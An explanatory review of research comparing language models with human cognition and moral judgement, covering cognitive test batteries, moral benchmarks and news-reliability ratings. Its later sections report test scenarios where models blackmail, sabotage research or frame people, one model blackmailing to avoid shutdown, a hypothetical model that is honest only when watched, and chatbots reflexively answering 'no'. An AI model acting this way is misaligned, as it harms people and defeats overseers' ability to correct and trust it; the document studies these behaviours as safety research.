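| 2-back: responses to ordinary letters | 7% | 33% | 42% |
| Stroop: extra errors caused by conflict | 5 points | 37 points | 9 points |
| Go/no-go: responses when the player should hold back | 21% | 25% | 0% |
| Quiz: AUC for telling right answers from wrong by stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Nine models are a small sample, and the 2-back figure is especially uncertain. Still, the go/no-go result shows one way a better model can become less humanlike. The average error rate across all models is close to the human rate, but the largest models never make the mistake that people make about a fifth of the time. On seven of the 13 tasks, over 70% of the models were more than one human standard deviation from the human average, and this distance did not consistently shrink as models got larger.

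Hou and colleagues did not give the text versions to any people, so some of the differences may come from the conversion to text. The effect is obvious in a word-learning test. People hear 16 words several times, recall about seven after the first round and improve with practice. The models recalled 13.5 after the first round because the list was still in their context, so their score is little evidence of how they learn.

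### Judgements from 258 experiments

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of experiments in *COGGYM*, converting 258 from 100 papers into a common format. Most concern everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident or whether a stack of objects will fall, and many of the questions have no correct answer. Each of fifty models answered every question ten times.

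The researchers compared the average answers of models and people using R², the squared correlation. The best result was 0.59 for experiments with text, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video. When they compared one half of the human participants with the other and adjusted for the smaller groups, R² was between 0.92 and 0.95. R² ignores some differences, so a model that rated every action 20 points more blameworthy than people did would still get a 1. The researchers therefore also compared the full spread of answers, and models were again further from people than one half of the participants was from the other.

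In CogGym, unlike in CogBattery, larger open models were consistently closer to people. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and R² was 0.81 for text. The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. In the 11 CogGym experiments for which the original papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%. Gemini also tended to resemble people more in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Improvement brings a model closer to people when they are usually right and it is less accurate than they are, but in CogBattery's go/no-go task, the largest models had improved beyond human performance.

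Wu and colleagues checked whether their conversions caused the poor fit. They recruited 521 new people to do 15 of the converted experiments. Their average answers had an R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini, so the conversion explains only part of the gap in these experiments. Some models had also been exposed to the original studies. Gemini gave the exact title of the paper for 29 of 175 studies, but recognising a study was not significantly related to how well its answers matched the human ones.

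CogGym covers much more than the other two batteries but provides less evidence about process. It doesn't analyse response times, and it leaves out tasks in which one choice affects what the player sees next. But Wu and colleagues suggest using the carefully designed conditions in its experiments to find out which parts of human reasoning a model captures. For instance, a model might infer what someone wants but not how much effort they would make to get it.

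### When the test causes the mismatch

A difference in behaviour doesn't prove a difference in process. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1960s distinction between competence (what a system knows or can do in principle) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so they may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

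Firestone gives three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Firestone and a colleague took the second approach with an image classifier. The classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and it seemed very unhumanlike when it labeled a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from some of the same labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

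In another case, people could recognise objects from small patches of a photograph, but their accuracy collapsed once the patches shrank past a certain size. The accuracy of neural networks declined gradually. However, the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people, and networks showed the same sudden collapse with patches chosen to suit them. The collapse therefore no longer distinguished networks from people, although the networks still relied on different parts of the picture.

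Some differences remain after this kind of check. Networks that classified photographs well were close to chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and Firestone could find no unfair constraint to explain the failure. Some researchers had taken this as a fundamental limit of networks that pass information in only one direction, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that such visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback.

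According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers have mostly used the distinction to question language models' good results. It applies equally to bad ones. A student can pass an exam by cheating or fail it because of nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer a false-belief question in the required format but gives the correct continuation of the story a higher probability. People in such experiments also often get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

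CogBattery contains several likely examples. Only three of the 54 models could reason before answering. Those three, none larger than 14 billion parameters, were the only ones to beat people at telling true matches from lures in the 2-back task. The quiz results also depended on how researchers measured confidence, because the probabilities a model gave to the two possible answers carried information missing from its stated confidence. When Hou and colleagues used those probabilities instead of stated confidence, the average AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.76 in the 41 models with enough data.

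In another task, players bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 models always made the same bet. Many of these constant bets probably reflected a preference for a label rather than a failure by the models to judge their own accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels around, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for.

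The same problem affects Rmus and colleagues' battery. In the information-sampling task, people were told that they would lose points for each tile they turned over and that they should keep the loss small. The agents' prompt didn't mention a penalty, though the screenshot may have. An agent that turned over more tiles than people did might have been following its instructions. In a memory task, people saw coloured squares flash on the screen and disappear, while the agents' prompt referred to both an image of the squares and the blank screen that followed. The agents also did badly on many tasks with moving pictures, which the researchers attribute to the agents seeing only snapshots.

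Even the difference in how people and agents clicked on CAPTCHAs could simply reflect how each selects tiles. A person has to move a mouse from one tile to the next, so it makes sense to click on neighbouring tiles in turn. An agent only has to name a tile, so the distance between tiles doesn't matter. A website can use the difference to keep out bots, whatever its cause. To find out whether agents look for traffic lights as people do, a researcher would first have to let people pick tiles by typing their numbers.

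Researchers also need to check matches this carefully. If they look for flaws in the test only when a model differs from people, and keep adjusting it until the difference disappears, they will find too many similarities. They can avoid this by choosing the controls before seeing the results and by giving people and models the same version of the task wherever possible.

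## Is a match on an alignment benchmark evidence of a shared mechanism?

Even after a fair test, researchers have to decide how much a match should change their minds about the process behind the model's answers. This matters in practice because a company may rely on a high alignment benchmark score when it lets a model moderate posts or give advice. Bayes' rule shows what researchers need to know besides the score.

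Suppose that before seeing any results, a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a model and people share a mechanism for some task. If they do, she expects a match on the benchmark with probability 0.9. (It isn't 1, because a badly worded question can hide a real similarity.) She also needs the probability of a match if they don't share a mechanism. Language models learn from human text, and developers then train them on people's ratings of their replies, so this could easily be 0.8. After a match, the probability of a shared mechanism is

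(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22

The match has barely changed her mind. If systems with a different mechanism passed the test only 10% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69.

The model could have the same score on both tests, but the likelihood ratio differs. This ratio is the probability of a match if the model and people share a mechanism, divided by the probability of a match if they don't. It is about 1.1 for the first test and 9 for the second. Researchers who disagree about the starting probability of a shared mechanism can still agree about the ratio. Someone who expects people and models to converge might start at 0.6, but the first test would only raise her estimate to 0.63.

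When a model matches people on many easy benchmarks, the later matches add very little evidence of a shared mechanism, because training on human text could explain all of them at once. If ten such benchmarks were independent and each had the first test's likelihood ratio, ten matches would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.2 to 0.45. The benchmarks are not independent, so the actual increase is smaller.

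### What changes the ratio

These probabilities are made up, but researchers can estimate the probability of a match without a shared mechanism by testing systems known to work differently from people. The earlier table of word-pair counts, which predicted reading times, is one such system.

Leaked questions can make a match much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second test was in the model's training data, and that a model which has seen the answers always matches. The probability of a match rises to 0.95 with a shared mechanism and to 0.55 without one, so after seeing a match, the researcher should assign a shared mechanism a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.69. Training directly on the target has a similar effect, as with the models that learned to imitate people's process signatures.

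Averaging over people can also hide how a model differs from individuals. If people split 70 to 30 on every dilemma in a set, they agree with the majority 70% of the time on average. A model that always sides with the majority gets a perfect score without resembling a typical person.

New questions help if they change something that affects the answer, such as the deciding fact in a famous dilemma. If only the names change, a model can still give a memorised answer. It can be even stronger evidence if a model makes the errors that a theory predicts for people. Suppose a theory predicts which of three wrong answers people will give to each of five questions. A system that got all five wrong at random would make all the predicted mistakes with probability (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%. The probability of a match would be higher if a misleading word drew both people and models to the same mistake, so researchers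 should try other wordings too.

### Judging news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six language models the homepages of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose experts apply written standards. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on the reliable outlets, and two models called about a third of those unreliable.

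The models did almost as well without the homepages. When they were given only an outlet's web address, the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1) fell from 0.86 to 0.78 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini. The models may have learned about the outlets' reputations, or even seen NewsGuard's ratings, in training. Their agreement with NewsGuard is therefore weak evidence that they evaluate an outlet's content as NewsGuard's experts do.

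In a second experiment, 50 people without expert training and a group of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups usually put factual accuracy first. The agents tended to rank transparency about ownership in the top three, while people often put it last or left it out. People also cared more about tone and writing quality.

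People and agents did not give the same verdicts, so this is not a case of reaching the same verdicts on different grounds. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups rated, the agents rejected 77% of those that people called reliable. People's verdicts also had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's. Showing that models reach the experts' conclusions on different grounds would require comparing the models with the experts. On ownership, at least, the agents looked more like professional fact-checkers than the 50 participants did.

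Loru and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models work through word associations and statistical patterns and don't really interpret the context. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Yet the same article says that people judge a headline partly by what they expect of its source. Someone who trusts a newspaper because of its name does something similar to a model that sees only the web address.

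The models' mistakes are better evidence that they rely on word associations. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. The researchers suspect that legitimate right-leaning outlets share some vocabulary with sites that spread misinformation. They could test this by changing an article's vocabulary but not its facts or sources.

### Moral verdicts and the reasons for them

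Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared verdicts and reasons on the same questions. They chose 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgements, and collected new answers from three human annotators for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of annotators on 88% to 89% of scenarios.

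A score of 89% is weak evidence of how a model handles the scenarios that divide people. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time, so with three annotators and two possible verdicts, all three must have agreed on about 82% of the scenarios. A model that got all of those right and guessed at random on the rest would match the majority 91% of the time, more often than any model in the study. The scenarios had also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

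For some scenarios, people and models also selected reasons why an action was wrong, such as that it caused harm, broke a promise or showed disrespect. The researchers measured overlap as the number of reasons that both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If a person picks harm and justice and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. When a question allowed only one reason, they counted how often the choices agreed.

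| Reasons compared | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind judging an excuse | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason for accepting or rejecting an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

A person and a model agreed on reasons less often than two people did, but the gap was modest. People often disagreed about the reasons, so there was no single set of human reasons for a model to share. The last column includes four smaller open models, which may have lowered its figures. The leading models resembled each other much more than people did, so even a model that matched people's average reasons might not reproduce their variety.

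Machidon and colleagues treat these reasons as what people and models say to support a verdict, which may not be what caused it. That is sensible, given the doubts about whether reasoning traces and the stocking shoppers' explanations reflect the actual causes.

### Scoring the reasoning

Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so verdicts may be a poor thing to score. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue for assessing whether a model's moral reasoning is reasonable and consistent. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) is a large benchmark of this kind. Philosophers wrote lists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain, and an automated judge checks a model's reasoning against each item. Scale Labs explains that the benchmark scores harmless outcomes and logical reasoning separately, and that a model can do well on harmlessness and badly on logic.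 The judge makes mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.76.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimates models. They gave models the same task as the philosophers, listing what a good analysis should contain, instead of asking for an analysis. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the models' ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

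This supports their claim that models have more knowledge of moral considerations than appears in their answers. It is much weaker evidence that models and philosophers reason in the same way. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. If very different models pass a test about equally well, passing it probably doesn't require a particular way of reasoning. A model can also list a consideration that then has no effect on its choice. The philosophers' lists describe a good answer and don't record how the philosophers reached their conclusions.

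Moral language may be easy to match too. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified explanations from 13 models by stage of moral development, where the highest stages appeal to general principles. It reports that models of all sizes overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages, which is unusual among people. Some models' justifications didn't fit their choices. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that alignment training may cause it, but the evidence is only correlational.

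### Changing the question

Researchers can avoid relying on stated reasons by changing a dilemma and seeing whether the verdict changes. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*. They first gave four language models and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In the dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias, and people have it too.

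Whether models match people on a benchmark can depend on which questions it includes. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, on the problems about the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. A benchmark with only the problems where altruism meant acting would have shown a close match.

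The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased a question. For example, if your roommate has a crisis while you're on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when asked if you should leave the call to help and when asked if you should stay on the call instead of helping. In scenarios based on a Reddit forum, the gap between the two phrasings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

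In a final study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur. So the chatbot's omission bias probably came from chatbot training, and people must get theirs in some other way. This difference in origin weakens the case that the shared bias comes from a shared way of thinking, though it doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. The comparison covers only one family of models, so other chatbots may have acquired the bias differently.

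Some apparent matches disappear after even smaller changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about how well models agree with people don't hold. If a match depends on the labels, there is no stable similarity for a shared mechanism to explain.

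### When agreement is enough

Someone who only needs the right labels may not care whether a model shares a mechanism with people. Suppose a website compares a model's decisions with its moderators' on a random sample of 1,000 posts, and they agree on 95%. Agreement across all the posts from which the sample was drawn is then probably between about 94% and 96%, whether or not the model thinks like a moderator.

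Davidson similarly proposes using the length of reasoning traces to find difficult posts for people to review. OpenAI already offers a reasoning model for moderation, gpt-oss-safeguard. A website could test the method without knowing why some traces are long, by checking whether its moderators disagree more often about the posts that produce them.

The 95% figure doesn't show which posts the model gets wrong. Scattered mistakes may do little harm, but the same number concentrated on one group's posts could be unacceptable. The models that rejected reliable right-leaning outlets had this kind of problem.

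The estimate also stops being reliable when the posts change. If users invent a new slur, a model that has learned a list of slurs will miss it, while a model that recognises contempt for a group may catch it. Both could have scored 95% on the original sample. The website can sample again and correct its mistakes, but this is a poor solution when a single mistake could do serious damage.

### Training for the test

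For this reason, safety researchers want to know whether good behaviour on a test will carry over to situations they haven't tested. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic. Their main test put models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples:

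| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Situations like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only helps them think about it, so they look quite different from the test. But these examples worked about as well as 28 times as much text about situations like the test.

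More importantly, training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, whereas the model trained on advice did best in the audit overall. Two models could therefore do almost equally well on the original test but behave differently in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it can hide a problem without doing much to fix it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, such training makes a good score probable even for a model that would misbehave elsewhere.

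The researchers believe that explaining why an action is right teaches a model more than showing it the action. One result strongly supports this. Misbehaviour on the test was about 1% when Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and 19% when the researchers skipped this step.

But reasons may not be the whole explanation. The largest set of test-like examples apparently contained plenty of ethical reasoning, but the model trained on it did worse in the audit than the one trained on advice. The variety of situations in the advice may also have helped. The researchers found separately that more varied training environments improved behaviour on the test.

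The "reasoning" in these examples was an explanation for the user, since the researchers had turned off the model's extended reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show what changed inside the model. It also didn't compare the model with people, so a model that behaved better in new situations may not have become more humanlike.

A model could also behave well on a test for strategic reasons. Suppose one model admits its mistakes because it treats honesty as important, and another does so only because it expects its developers to retrain it if they catch it lying. Both give the expected answer when the developers are obviously watching, but the second might lie if it concluded that nobody was watching. More questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two models, but a test that convinced them they could lie without being caught might.

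### Would a humanlike process be desirable?

If a model really shared people's moral reasoning, it might handle new situations in ways that people would recognise as sensible. People would also find it easier to anticipate its mistakes, because they have a lot of experience with human ones. Machidon and colleagues add that people need to recognise a model's reasons to challenge them.

Some human biases may be useful. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, give the example of two treatments, one described as having a 10% death rate and the other a 90% survival rate. Most people prefer the second, although the numbers mean the same thing. But a doctor's choice of words may also tell a patient how the treatment compares with the alternatives, and a model that ignored the wording would miss this information.

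Dentella and colleagues also argue that removing a bias doesn't make a model neutral. If a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one, a car with an omission bias would carry straight on, and a car without it might turn. Developers have to make a moral choice whether they remove a human bias or leave it in place, and in both cases they have good reason to be open about it.

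The case for humanlike reasoning is weaker when people's habits are harmful. A biased doctor affects her own patients, but a popular model can repeat the same bias to millions of users. Human self-preservation would be especially unwelcome in a system that people may need to switch off. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from serving its goal, and decided to blackmail an employee. A model could do this without a human fear of death, but such a fear could make matters worse.

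The same researchers nevertheless used human psychology to improve Claude's behaviour. They trained models on about 12,000 stories in which AI characters set healthy boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding the stories to other training documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological details mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

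Developers can accept some parts of human thinking and reject others. People are much less prone than chatbots to answer "no" to both versions of a question, so on this point a more humanlike model would be better. Dentella and colleagues also have doubts about correcting this bias, but a developer can require the two answers to be consistent without deciding whether you should leave the call. Consistency isn't enough to correct omission bias, because a model could consistently prefer inaction and still be wrong about when to act.
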